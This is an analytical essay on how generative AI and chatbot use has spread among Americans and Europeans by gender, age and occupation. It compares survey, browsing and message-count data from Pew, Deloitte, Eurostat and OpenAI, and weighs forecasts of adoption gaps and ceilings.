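Price doesn't explain which products stopped at a minority of users. Twitter is free and stopped there, while smartphones cost far more and reached nearly everybody. Smart speakers are cheap, yet in 2019, 34% of adults in households earning $75,000 or more had one, compared with 15% of those in households earning under $30,000.

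Dependence on other users may have limited Twitter and cryptocurrency, but it does not explain why some technologies stopped at a minority and others did not. Twitter is dull without people to follow, and cryptocurrency is useless for shopping unless the shop accepts it. Among the few Americans who paid with cryptocurrency in 2025, the most common main reason was that the recipient preferred it, according to the Federal Reserve. But social media as a whole depends on other users just as heavily and has reached 85%, while smart speakers stopped at a minority even though they work well alone.

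Six products are too few to settle any of this. If two of the six share a trait purely by chance, those two will be the internet and smartphones, the two successes, one time in fifteen. A researcher who tried ten such unrelated traits would have about an even chance of finding at least one that only the successes shared.

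## Generative AI and gender

In 2023, 20% of American men and 11% of American women told the consultancy Deloitte that they had experimented with generative AI or used it for projects and tasks. The gap was 0.7 in log-odds, wider than the smartphone gap of 2011 (0.4) and a little narrower than the cryptocurrency gap of 2021 (0.9). Women caught up with men on smartphones within a few years but fell further behind on cryptocurrency, so the size of the generative AI gap was little help in forecasting whether it would narrow or widen.

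Late in 2024, Deloitte predicted that American women's use of generative AI would equal or exceed men's by the end of 2025. It based this on a single year's change in its consumer survey. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions, the share of women who had tried or used generative AI rose from 11% to 33%, and the share of men from 20% to 44%. Women's use had tripled while men's had grown by a factor of 2.2, and at those rates women would soon catch up.

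### Three ways to extend one year's change

In percentage points, the gap grew from 9 to 11. If women and men each repeated that year's gains, women would reach 55% and men 68%, and at that pace women would never catch up.

The growth multiples Deloitte relied on make women's and men's adoption rates converge, but at an implausibly high level. Tripling women's 33% gives 99%, and multiplying men's 44% by 2.2 gives 97%. Tripling the women's rate again the next year would give 297%, which is impossible. Multiples describe the early, nearly exponential part of an S-curve well, but by 2024 Americans were already moving past that part.

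A linear trend in log-odds keeps the projected shares below 100%. The log-odds gap between men and women shrank from 0.70 to 0.47 in the year before the 2024 survey. At that pace it would close about two years later, in 2026, with both at about 88%.

| Method | Women, 2025 | Men, 2025 | Average of the two | Women draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in percentage points | 55% | 68% | 62% | Never |
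| Growth multiples | 99% | 97% | 98% | 2025 |
| Line in log-odds | 66% | 71% | 69% | 2026, at about 88% |

The date when the log-odds lines meet is sensitive to small survey errors. If the true shares in 2023 were 12% of women and 19% of men, each one point away from Deloitte's figure, the lines meet in 2030. If they were 10% and 21%, the lines meet in 2025. Errors of one point are common in a survey of a few thousand people.

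All three methods overestimated the level of use within a year. In the next edition of the Deloitte survey, run in June 2025, Fineberg, Hupfer and colleagues found that 53% of 3,524 consumers were experimenting with generative AI or using it regularly, up from 38% in 2024. The lowest of the three estimates, implied by the percentage-point line, was 62%.

### Near parity at half of adults

The best test of Deloitte's date is a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted two months after it, in February 2026. It found that 50% of men and 47% of women use AI chatbots, up from 39% and 28% in 2024. The three-point gap is close to the smallest detectable with a sample of this size, and Pew describes men and women as equally likely to use chatbots.

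Deloitte was nearly right about parity, but women reached it with about half of them using chatbots, whereas the trend had implied nearly all. A forecaster who assumed that the gap would persist would have done worse. Given Pew's 2024 figures and the men's rate for 2026, holding the ratio between the sexes fixed gives 36% of women using chatbots in 2026, and holding the log-odds gap fixed gives 38%. Both are at least nine points too low.

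Slower growth explains much of the narrowing of the gender gap. If men's use rose evenly between Deloitte's two surveys, men passed 33% about half a year before women did. The same calculation with Pew's figures also puts men about half a year ahead in 2026. When men's use was rising by 24 points a year, a lead of half a year produced a gap of 11 points. By 2026 men's use was rising by six or seven points a year, and the same lead produced a gap of only about three points. The gender gap in American internet use closed in much the same way after 2000. This is a rough calculation from two pairs of surveys with different questions, but a constant lead of about half a year accounts for both gaps.

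Part of the narrowing may come from a change in the survey's wording. In 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. The 2026 figures count people who say they ever use one. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have answered yes to the old question but might well answer no to the new one. If more men than women did this, the new wording alone would narrow the gap.

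The wording can't explain all of it, because another survey series moved in the same direction. S&P Global's *Adoption of generative AI tools is skyrocketing in the US* (2025), based on 2,500 internet users in each wave, reports that men's share of ChatGPT's American users fell from 56% to 50% in a year. If equal numbers of men and women are online, men went from 27% more likely than women to use ChatGPT to equally likely. Pew's survey also found equal use of ChatGPT, at 44% of each sex.

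Men still use generative AI more often than women. In Pew's 2026 survey, 27% of men and 20% of women used chatbots daily, or 54% of male users and 43% of female users. In Deloitte's 2024 survey, 43% of male users and 34% of female users used generative AI at least once a day. The surveys define users slightly differently, but they show no sign that the gap in daily use is closing. Deloitte had warned in its forecast that equal adoption would not automatically make generative AI part of women's everyday work.

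Men also use more products. Among men, 29% use Google's Gemini, compared with 20% of women. The shares are 22% and 13% for Microsoft's Copilot, 11% and 4% for xAI's Grok, and 9% and 4% for Anthropic's Claude. Only Meta AI is slightly more popular with women, at 15% compared with 13% of men. Of the seven brands that Pew listed, the average male user uses 2.6 and the average female user 2.2.

At work, 40% of employed men and 35% of employed women use chatbots. In Bick and colleagues' late 2024 survey, the figures were 29.1% and 23.5%. Use by both sexes has therefore grown by more than ten percentage points, while the gap has stayed between five and six.

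### First names on ChatGPT

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can count its users without a survey. It doesn't ask their gender, so its researchers infer it from first names. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues followed the product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. They found that men's large early lead among users had narrowed dramatically.

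According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), roughly 80% of weekly ChatGPT users in early 2023 had typically male names. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the share of users with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Gizmodo reports that 48% of users had masculine names by June 2025.

In the year to the start of 2024, the feminine share rose by about 17 points. A forecaster who extended that rise in a straight line would have predicted parity in the autumn of 2024 and more than 60% by July 2025. The share did keep rising, but more slowly than that. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports further gains in the first quarter, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), from June, attributes most usage worldwide to people with typically feminine names.

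Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) cautions that names can indicate broad trends but are not a scientifically accurate measure of use by gender. OpenAI matches first names against outside lists, accepts a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender, and drops everyone else. If its lists covered women's names 8% more often than men's, a group with equal numbers of men and women would appear 52% feminine. The exact feminine share therefore means little. Its rise from 20% to 52% is far too large to come from such an error, unless the mix of countries and names among ChatGPT's users also changed a great deal.

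Women's share of ChatGPT's users also doesn't measure the rate at which women use generative AI. If men left a mostly male ChatGPT for Claude or Gemini, its user base would become more balanced even if no more women had taken up generative AI. Pew's figures by product give this concern some support, since men lead on nearly every product except ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a series that runs to September 2026, covers only the plans that individuals manage for themselves. It also leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, where men's lead is probably larger. However, the series counts messages rather than people, so the rise in the feminine share is not only due to women opening accounts they seldom use.

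### Surveys in which men still lead

Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people across many countries with estimates of the gender balance among users of popular AI platforms. Men used generative AI more than women across regions, sectors and occupations, and Otis and colleagues called the gap nearly universal.

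In 2026 Katelyn Cranney, Solène Delecourt and Rembrand Koning, three of the same researchers, extended this to 76 sources in more than 100 countries. *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) summarises their results. Among about 319,000 respondents in studies that covered both sexes, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI. The relative gap narrowed, then stalled at around 16% from early 2025. Traffic data also showed that women spent less time than men in the ten most visited AI tools, and that this gap was widening for the most advanced products. Cranney and her co-authors expect the gap to shrink as people become familiar with the tools, but not to close unless institutions and workplaces change.

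The percentages in this literature are calculated from different bases. *Are women missing out on AI*, an essay on the early research, reports that women are 24.6% less likely than men to use generative AI. In the 2026 figures, men's rate is 22% higher than women's, which makes women 18% less likely than men to use it. The gap has therefore narrowed more than a comparison of 24.6% with 22% suggests.

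The stall in the relative gap matters more for forecasting than its average. If women adopt generative AI a fixed time behind men, the relative gap should keep shrinking as use grows. With the log-odds gap held at the pooled figure of 0.35, the relative gap falls from 22% when 48% of men use generative AI to 16% when 60% do and 12% when 70% do. If the relative gap really has stayed at 16% while use kept climbing, women's use is further behind than a fixed delay would predict, and it becomes more plausible that it will level off below men's.

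Alternatively, newer sources may come from countries where generative AI arrived later and women lag further behind. The average could then stay the same even as the gap closed in every country, much as ITU's worldwide internet ratio barely changed for six years although Africa's improved. The summary figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

European evidence from 2024 doesn't settle whether the gender gap is a lag or a lasting difference. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), an analysis of workers in 35 countries, found that men were 4.1 percentage points more likely than women to use generative AI at work. The gap was larger after controlling for education and experience, because women had more of the characteristics that usually go with use and still used it less. The paper leaves open whether the gap will last, but mentions later research that found much smaller differences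 by late 2025. Deloitte had forecast that European countries would close the gap by about late 2026.

Italy's gap was far wider. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) estimates that Italian women have 60% lower odds of using generative AI than men, after adjusting for age, education, income and region. If half of the men in a group use it, that means 29% of the women do. The gap was 5.0 percentage points at ages 18 to 34 and 17.3 points at 65 and over. American internet use in 2005 had a similar pattern, with parity among the young and a wide gap among the old, and its overall gap later closed.

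### Why the sources disagree

The most obvious reason the gender gap varies between surveys is that they cover different countries. In Britain, Stanton and Lee (2024), in *Generative AI*, found that 43% of men and 28% of women had used generative AI, a wider gap than in Deloitte's American survey of the same year. In Ukraine, 69% of women and 59% of men use AI in their everyday activities, according to 24 Канал's *Чоловіки чи жінки* (2026), a news report on a July survey.

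| Source | What it measures | Men | Women | Men's rate relative to women's | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | Ever used a chatbot, US | 39% | 28% | 39% higher | 0.50 |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Uses chatbots, US | 50% | 47% | 6% higher | 0.12 |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Uses chatbots daily, US | 27% | 20% | 35% higher | 0.39 |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Uses ChatGPT, US | 44% | 44% | Equal | 0 |
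| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Uses Gemini, US | 29% | 20% | 45% higher | 0.49 |
| Stanton and Lee, 2024 | Has used generative AI, UK | 43% | 28% | 54% higher | 0.66 |
| Ethier, 2026 | Pooled studies, all years | 47.8% | 39.3% | 22% higher | 0.35 |
| 24 Канал, 2026 | Uses AI in everyday activities, Ukraine | 59% | 69% | 14% lower | −0.44 |

In a single survey of one country in one week, the gender gap ranged from zero to 45%, depending on whether the question was about ChatGPT, Gemini, any chatbot or daily use. Studies that count ChatGPT accounts and those that measure time spent on ten tools can therefore find different gaps and both be right.

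Some of the difference between countries comes from unequal access to the internet rather than from AI itself. OpenAI lists Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia among the countries where messages from feminine names most exceed those from masculine ones, and Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali among those at the opposite extreme. Women in South Asia are 25% less likely than men to use mobile internet, according to GSMA. Even if women who are online there were as likely as online men to use ChatGPT, men would be 57% of its users. That part of the gap will close as women get online, which has been happening slowly in South Asia.

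The pooled 47.8% and 39.3% also combine years when the gap was wide with years when it was narrower, so they describe an average of the recent past. Pew's two surveys alone show how much the gap can change in that time. I would trust Pew for the current American gap in ever-use, but the pooled studies are a reason not to assume that the gap is the same in other countries.

### Explanations for the gap

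Unequal access is the easiest explanation for the gender gap to test, and the evidence is against it. Otis and colleagues collected new data on men and women who had the same opportunity to try generative AI, and the gap remained. eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* reports that the study took place in Kenya. Unequal access therefore can't be the only reason men led there. The gap could still be temporary, because a group that is only slower to try new technology would also lag in a test of first use.

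Familiarity explains more of the gap. In the British survey of 2024, 67% of men and 52% of women had heard of generative AI. Among those who had heard of it, 64% of men and 54% of women had used it. If as many women as men had heard of it, and the same share of those women had used it, 36% of women would have been users and the gap would have been 7 points instead of 15. If only as many men as women had heard of it, the gap would have been about 5 points. Differences in awareness can therefore explain between half and two-thirds of the British gap. This is an upper estimate, because women who hadn't heard of generative AI by 2024 may have been less interested in it anyway.

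An awareness gap should disappear once everybody has heard of a product, and almost all American men and women now have some familiarity with AI. Men are still more likely than women to have heard a lot about chatbots (48% to 38%), but use is almost equal. Whether people have ever used a chatbot seems to have depended more on hearing about chatbots at all than on hearing a lot about them.

Deloitte emphasized trust most in explaining the gender gap. Among Americans who had tried generative AI by 2024, 31% of men and 18% of women had high trust that its providers would keep their data secure. But Deloitte's survey found no such trust gap in the technology industry, where more than 40% of both male and female users had high trust. In that industry, 78% of men and 70% of women used generative AI, compared with 40% of men and 32% of women outside it. The gap in use was eight points in both groups,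 so equal trust did not eliminate it.

In the technology industry, more women (44%) than men (33%) had moved past experimenting and used generative AI for projects and tasks. Trust may affect how much people use a tool more than whether they try it, although women in the industry were also much more likely than other women to have an employer who encouraged them to use generative AI.

Trust is no better at predicting adoption over time. Fineberg and colleagues report that the share of American consumers who thought the benefits of online services outweighed their privacy concerns fell from 58% in 2024 to 48% in 2025. Use of generative AI rose by 15 percentage points over the same period, so people evidently try chatbots despite worrying about their data.

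Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt*, argue that women's perceptions of AI's social and ethical consequences, rather than access or ability, drive the gap. Among young people who saw AI as a threat to mental health, men led by 24.6 points in frequent use at work. The lead was 15.0 points among those who feared for the labour market and 11.0 points among those worried about climate harm. Among people who were optimistic about AI, there was almost no gap in work use.

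The widest gender gap, 48.9 points in personal use, was among people who had strong digital skills and saw AI as a mental health risk. This is evidence against the idea that women use AI less because they lack skills. But the figure is the largest of many noisy estimates, so it is probably an overestimate. The comparison also can't show whether the worry came before the low use. People who use chatbots often may come to worry less about them, as Deloitte's figures on women's feelings at different stages of use seem to suggest.

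American women have since almost caught up with men in using chatbots, though they are more worried about AI. In 2026, Pew found that 33% of women expected AI to affect them personally for the worse over the next 20 years and 17% for the better, while men were evenly split. It also found that 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Women don't like AI. They have reasons* (Peck, 2026) reports on another survey that found women far more negative than men. If worry kept people from using chatbots, women should have stayed well behind. Worry remains a reasonable explanation for the gap in daily use, since people who would rather not depend on a technology can still use it occasionally.

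The gender gap in frequent use at work also narrowed in Stephany and Duszynski's own data, from 3.5 percentage points in 2023 to 2.2 in 2024. Frequent use rose from 11.5% to 15.2% among men and from 8.0% to 13.0% among women. The gap narrowed even though, by their account, concerns about the technology were the main factor holding back women's use during this period.

Women may also be penalised more than men for using AI. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged the same AI-assisted CV under a man's name or a woman's. Reviewers were twice as likely to doubt the woman's competence, and one excused the man as having needed "a bit of help". In *When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report, Seo and Chung add that women rate their own competence lower and have less time to learn new tools because they do more of the housework and care. Such a penalty could reduce women's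 use of AI or lead some women to hide it. If women hide their use, surveys would overstate the gender gap, and counts of accounts by first name would be more accurate.

Rules seem to affect men and women differently too. *Are women missing out on AI* cites a Norwegian study in which banning AI opened large gender gaps in use, presumably because more men ignored the ban. A gap with that cause could open or close quickly when schools and employers change their policies, so forecasters would have no basis for expecting it to close steadily.

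None of these explanations is strong enough to forecast with. Awareness comes closest, because it predicts that the gender gap closes as a product becomes widely known, as happened with the gap in ever having used generative AI. The gap in daily use could come from attitudes, the kinds of jobs people have or the penalty women face for being seen to use AI, and no survey separates these well.

### What parity would add

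If American women used chatbots at the same rate as men, total use would rise from 49% to about 50%. The increase would be about 1.5 percentage points, half of the three-point gap between men and women. Because Pew's figures are rounded, the true increase is between one and two points.

Even when the gender gap was wide, narrowing it accounted for only about a quarter of the growth that followed. In 2024, 33% of adults had used a chatbot, and men led women by 11 points. A forecast that assumed women would catch up and nothing else would change would have predicted about 39%, but use reached 49% by 2026. Men's use rose by 11 points and women's by 19. If women had only matched men's gain, total use would have risen by 11 points, and women's additional gain added about four more.

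Closing the gap in daily use would matter more. It would add 3.5 points to a share of 23% or 24%, which is about 15% more daily users and enough to affect a company's demand forecast. In the pooled worldwide studies, closing the 8.5-point gap would add about four points.

How much further use grows among men matters more for the American total. The share of men using chatbots rose from 39% to 50% in the two years to February 2026, so the leading group was still growing, as it had been with smartphones but not with smart speakers. The gap between men and women does not help forecast how many of the remaining half of men will ever use chatbots.

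## Generative AI and age

Chatbot use among Americans differs far more by age than by sex. In February 2026, use was three percentage points higher among men than among women, and 43 points higher among adults under 30 than among those over 65. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) gives figures for four age groups from two surveys eighteen months apart.

| Age | August 2024 | February 2026 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
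|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 11 | 0.46 |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 20 | 0.81 |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 17 | 0.78 |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 11 | 0.78 |
| All adults | 33% | 49% | 16 | 0.67 |

The gap in use between the youngest and oldest adults was 43 percentage points in both surveys. The ratio of their usage rates fell from 4.6 to 2.9, because use nearly doubled among over-65s and grew by only a fifth among under-30s. The log-odds gap fell from 2.19 to 1.87. If the 2024 survey was about as precise as the later one, that fall is a little under twice its standard error, so the log-odds gap has probably narrowed, but sampling error could account for the change.

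Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. This probably lowered the figure for young adults more than for other age groups, because young adults did most of the early experimenting and those who gave up may no longer be counted.

That may be why the youngest group gained 0.46 in log-odds while the other three gained about 0.8 each. But under-30s may also be nearing a ceiling. If their underlying growth rate matched everyone else's, a ceiling of about 79% would produce the slowdown. Pew Research Center's figures for ChatGPT alone are a second hint of this, because use rose in every age group except the youngest in the year after early 2025. Rising use in the leading group distinguished smartphones from smart speakers, so a pause among young adults would matter more to a forecaster than the unchanged 43-point gap. But it is too early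 to call it a pause, because the margin of error for under-30s is 4.3 points. If their true shares were 52% and 70%, they gained as much in log-odds as everyone else.

### Internet users in 2000

Chatbot users in 2026 have nearly the same age profile as internet users had in 2000, according to Pew Research Center.

| Age | Internet, 2000 | Chatbots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 70% | 66% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 61% |
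| 50–64 | 46% | 42% |
| 65 and over | 14% | 23% |
| All adults | 52% | 49% |

Low use among older people is weak evidence that chatbots are close to their limit. The internet had a wider age gap at the same overall level of use and later reached about 96% of adults. Smartphones had a similar age profile in 2012, when 66% of under-30s and 13% of over-65s owned one.

The age profile of chatbot users is a weak reason to expect chatbots to reach 96%. The internet and smartphones both succeeded, while cryptocurrency, Twitter, smart speakers and smartwatches have never reached half of American adults. None of them can therefore show what a product with this profile looks like before it stalls at 60% or 70%. We also can't identify a ceiling from one snapshot, because a group that is adopting late can look the same at this stage as a group that will level off lower.

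Older people also lag for different reasons now than they did with the internet. The cost of equipment and a monthly bill matters less, since 89% of over-65s are already online and ChatGPT has a free version. The age profile fits two interpretations of this change. Older people could take up chatbots faster than they took up the internet, which is consistent with the 23% against 14%. But those who can try a chatbot for free and still don't could also be more likely to have decided against it.

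### If every age group caught up with the youngest

If every group reached the 66% of the under-30s, adult use would rise from 49% to 66%, or by 17 points. That is more than ten times what closing the gender gap would add. About 10 of the 17 points would come from over-65s, 6 from people aged 50 to 64 and fewer than 2 from people aged 30 to 49. (This assumes that under-30s are 20% of adults, the next two groups 33% and 24%, and over-65s 23%, which reproduces Pew's total.)

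Total use could rise above 66%, because use among the youngest group can keep growing. The same calculation in August 2024 would have given 55%, a level that people in their thirties and forties passed within eighteen months. For the internet in 2000, it would have given 70%, which total use passed by 2007. Total use could also stay below 66%, since older groups may never reach that level and young people may stop using chatbots, as some evidently did after ChatGPT's initial novelty.

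Under-30s must have passed 23%, the over-65s' latest share, between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and August 2024, when they were at 55%. Over-65s are therefore between one and a half and just over three years behind. If that delay stays constant, they would reach 66% by spring 2029 at the latest. If their log-odds instead keep growing at the recent rate, they would reach it in autumn 2029, though an error of one percentage point in each survey could move that date to anywhere between early 2029 and late 2030.

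All of these dates are probably too early. With both the internet and smartphones, older people's delay grew as use spread, so the delay measured at 23% is probably shorter than the delay at 66%.

### Browsing records and messages

Surveys depend on what people remember and admit to. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, instead used web browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households. The measurement company Comscore collects these records from households that agree to install its tracking software. Blank and colleagues counted a household as having used ChatGPT once somebody had visited its website, and grouped households by the age of the household head.

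| Households | Late 2023 | Mid-2024 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 14.1% | 18.0% | 24.1% |
| Middle-aged | 11.3% | 14.5% | 21.0% |
| Old | 6.3% | 7.9% | 10.6% |

Between late 2023 and late 2024, the gap in generative AI use between young and old households grew from 8 to 13.5 percentage points. Blank and colleagues describe a growing divide with little sign of convergence. However, the ratio between the two groups' usage rates rose only from 2.24 to 2.27, and the log-odds gap only from 0.89 to 0.98. These changes are close to what a fixed delay between the two groups would produce at this stage.

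The browsing data and Pew's surveys are compatible, because a delay in adoption makes the percentage-point gap between age groups widen before it narrows. The browsing records end in December 2024, when only 16% of households had used ChatGPT on a home computer. Pew's two surveys cover a later stage of adoption, when the gap had stopped growing.

The records also miss phone use, and young people probably use ChatGPT on phones more than older people do, so the true gap may be wider. Students living with their parents count toward older households, which also makes the gap look narrower than it is between individuals.

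Blank and colleagues also tested whether households adopted ChatGPT because it suited what they already did online. They measured the share of each household's 2021 browsing time spent on websites whose main activities a chatbot could mostly perform, such as encyclopedias and homework sites. Households with a higher share were more likely to adopt, even among those of the same age and income in the same city. The share was 11.7% for young households and 9.9% for old ones. Applying their estimate to that difference explains about 0.3 points of the 13.5-point age gap in adoption. This is a rough extrapolation, since the estimate compares households of the same age, but it suggests that older people had nearly as much use for a chatbot at home as younger people and adopted it less than half as often.

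ChatGPT messages skew even more toward the young. In the study by Chatterji and colleagues, users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages, according to Gizmodo, although they are under a fifth of the world's adults. David Deming, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette in *The fear* that he had expected young people to be heavier users but was surprised by the scale.

The 46% is a share of messages rather than people, so a young person who sends fifty messages a day counts fifty times as much as an older person who sends one. The study left out minors and could classify only users who had told OpenAI their age, which young people may be more willing to do.

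OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a larger share of ChatGPT messages in nearly every country than a year earlier. Their share typically rose by about five percentage points, and by more than ten in France and Czechia. Some of the rise comes from existing users turning 35, but a year of ageing could hardly account for more than one or two points. According to OpenAI, under-35s still sent the most messages in the first quarter of 2026.

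### Europe

The European Union has a wider age gap than the United States. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* reports that 64% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI in 2025, with the share falling steadily with age to 7% among those aged 65 to 74. The gap is 57 percentage points, or 3.2 in log-odds.

Overall use in the EU was 32.7%, almost exactly the American level of August 2024, when the American age gap was 43 percentage points, or 2.2 in log-odds. Eurostat's youngest group is narrower than Pew's and includes people still at school, which widens the gap. Its oldest group excludes everyone over 74, which probably makes the gap look smaller. Eurostat also defines use more strictly, counting only use in the last three months to create content such as text, images or code (Our World in Data, 2026). The survey covered about 330,000 people, so sampling error is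 less of a problem than with Pew. But Eurostat first asked the question in 2025, so there is no earlier wave to show whether the gap is changing.

Much of the young Europeans' lead comes from studying. *Cyprus youth among top AI users as generative tools surge in 2025* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports Eurostat figures showing that 39.3% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI for formal education, compared with 9.4% of everyone aged 16 to 74. For private purposes, the shares were 44.2% and 25.1%. For work, they were almost the same, at 15.8% and 15.1%, partly because many people aged 16 to 24 don't have a job yet. A forecaster who expects this generation's usage to stay at 64% is assuming that students will find other uses for the tools after they finish studying. Many will, since they already use them privately, but the survey doesn't measure how many.

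### How older people use chatbots

The next table gives Pew's 2026 figures on use, awareness and attitudes by age. The third column shows daily users as a share of all users in each age group.

| Age | Use chatbots daily | Daily users as a share of users | Heard nothing about chatbots | Extremely or very confident using them | Expect AI to harm society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 47% | 5% | 31% | 48% |
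| 30–49 | 34% | 56% | 7% | 23% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 19% | 45% | 11% | 12% | 38% |
| 65 and over | 7% | 30% | 30% | 6% | 35% |

Daily use peaks among people in their thirties and forties, though their lead over the youngest adults is within the margin of error. The 24-point gap in daily use between the youngest and oldest adults is about as large in log-odds (1.8) as the gap in any use. The gender gap, by contrast, has almost closed for any use but remains for daily use.

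Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues found in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) that almost a third of over-65s had heard nothing about chatbots. However, lack of awareness explains only a small part of the age gap. Among people who had heard of chatbots, about 33% of over-65s used one, compared with 69% of under-30s. If 95% of over-65s had heard of chatbots, as under-30s have, and a third of them still used one, 31% of over-65s would be users instead of 23%, closing 8 points of the 43-point gap. In the British survey of 2024, by contrast, awareness could explain at least half of the gap between men and women.

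Older users mostly use chatbots to look things up. Nearly nine in ten users over 65 search for information with them, slightly more than among users under 30, and about half ask for medical advice, compared with four in ten younger users. They are much less likely to make images (about a fifth, compared with half) or to use chatbots for fun. Looking things up gives older people a practical reason to start using chatbots, but a search engine can meet much of the same need, especially now that results often begin with an AI summary. Some older people may therefore use generative AI for years without opening a chatbot.

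Retirement also contributes to the age gap. Pew found that 41% of employed people under 30 use chatbots for work, compared with 18% of employed people over 65, but most people over 65 have no employer to introduce them to the tools.

### Why non-users stay away

Most Americans who don't use chatbots are over 50. Based on the population shares above, over-65s make up about a third of non-users and people aged 50 to 64 a little over a quarter. In *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues gave non-users five possible reasons. Pew published the answers only for non-users as a whole, so they are weighted toward older people but don't describe them exactly.

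| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concern about personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust the accuracy | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how | 29% | 55% |
| Others would judge them | 3% | 14% |

Lack of interest was also a leading reason for staying offline in 2010, and most of the people who gave it have since changed their minds or been replaced by younger people. Not knowing how to use a chatbot is easier to fix, since a grandchild can demonstrate one in a few minutes, but only 29% call it a major reason for not using one. In 2013, 66% of offline over-65s said they would need help to go online.

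Among non-users, 5% thought it extremely or very likely that they would use a chatbot within a year, 16% thought it somewhat likely, 12% were unsure and 67% thought it unlikely. If only the most confident 5% started, total use would reach about 52% in February 2027. If everyone who thought it at least somewhat likely started, total use would reach 60%, the same level as if growth continued at its recent pace.

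The 40% of non-users who said they were "not at all likely" to start are about a fifth of all adults. If they never start, adoption can't exceed about 80%. The equivalent ceiling for the internet, from the 2000 survey, turned out too low. The ceiling for chatbots is even less reliable because the question covered only the next twelve months.

### Pessimistic young users

Young adults use chatbots more than any other age group and are the most pessimistic about AI. According to Pew Research Center, 48% of under-30s think AI will be bad for society over the next 20 years and 14% think it will be good. They are also more pessimistic than older people about how AI will affect their own lives, with 37% expecting a negative effect and 20% a positive one. Over-65s are less negative largely because more of them are unsure.

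Some young chatbot users must share these views. Among under-30s, 34% don't use a chatbot and 48% expect AI to harm society. Even if every non-user expected harm, the remaining 14% would be users, so at least one young user in five expects AI to harm society. The real share is probably much higher. Students and office workers can disapprove of a technology and still use it to meet deadlines.

Attitudes are therefore a poor explanation for the age gap. If pessimism kept people away, the youngest adults would use chatbots least. Pessimism could still affect how long they keep using them. Among under-30s, 25% say chatbots help their creativity and 20% say they hurt it. That 20% amounts to about three in ten young users, compared with only about one in ten users over 65. If young people cut back for this reason, daily use would fall before the share who say they "ever use" a chatbot.

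### What ageing alone could add by 2035

Even if no American adult started or stopped using chatbots after February 2026, total use would change as young people become adults and older people die. A rough calculation for early 2035 starts with 100 adults divided by age as above, assuming that 11 of them die by then (eight of today's over-65s, two aged 50 to 64 and one aged 30 to 49), that 14 children turn 18 and use chatbots at the 66% rate of today's under-30s, and that there is no migration.

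| Group, by age in 2026 | Alive in 2035 | Share using chatbots | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 14 | 66% | 9.2 |
| 18–29 | 20 | 66% | 13.2 |
| 30–49 | 32 | 61% | 19.5 |
| 50–64 | 22 | 42% | 9.2 |
| 65 and over | 15 | 23% | 3.5 |
| Total | 103 | 53% | 54.6 |

Cohort replacement alone would raise chatbot use from 49% to about 53% in nine years. If 90% of the new adults used chatbots, the total would be 56%. The assumption that nobody stops using them matters just as much. If a quarter of today's users under 30 gave up chatbots after leaving education, the total would be only 50%. Cohort replacement gave a reliable minimum for internet use because few people who went online left for good. It gives a less reliable minimum for chatbots, which have existed for only four years.

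The effect on older people would be larger. By 2035 nearly half of the over-65s will be people who were 56 to 64 in 2026. If they keep using chatbots at the 42% rate of their present age group, use among over-65s will rise from 23% to about 32%, even if no older person starts using chatbots. The actual figure would be a little lower, because people in their early sixties probably use chatbots less than people in their early fifties.

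Ageing would add about four points to total use over nine years. In the eighteen months to February 2026, use rose by 16 points, nearly all of it from adults who changed their habits.

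## Generative AI and occupation

Generative AI use varies even more by occupation than by age. Between August 2025 and May 2026, 87% of American computer and information research scientists used it for their jobs, compared with 14% of janitors and 5% of animal caretakers. If the nature of a job limits how many of its workers can use the technology, a forecaster could estimate that limit for each occupation and add up the limits. Most of the data needed already exists, because economists rate how much of each job AI could help with.

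### Use at work in 2026

The occupational figures come from Bick and colleagues, who surveyed nearly 14,000 employed Americans aged 18 to 64 in four waves. Respondents gave their job title, saw the ten most important tasks in that occupation, and reported which of these they did and which they regularly did with generative AI. In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 26.5% in late 2024, according to a working paper by the same economists.

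They call this use "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only one out of six. The highest rate for any single task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Programmers can reach 81% because they have several tasks that suit AI, and a programmer who uses it for just one of them counts as a user.

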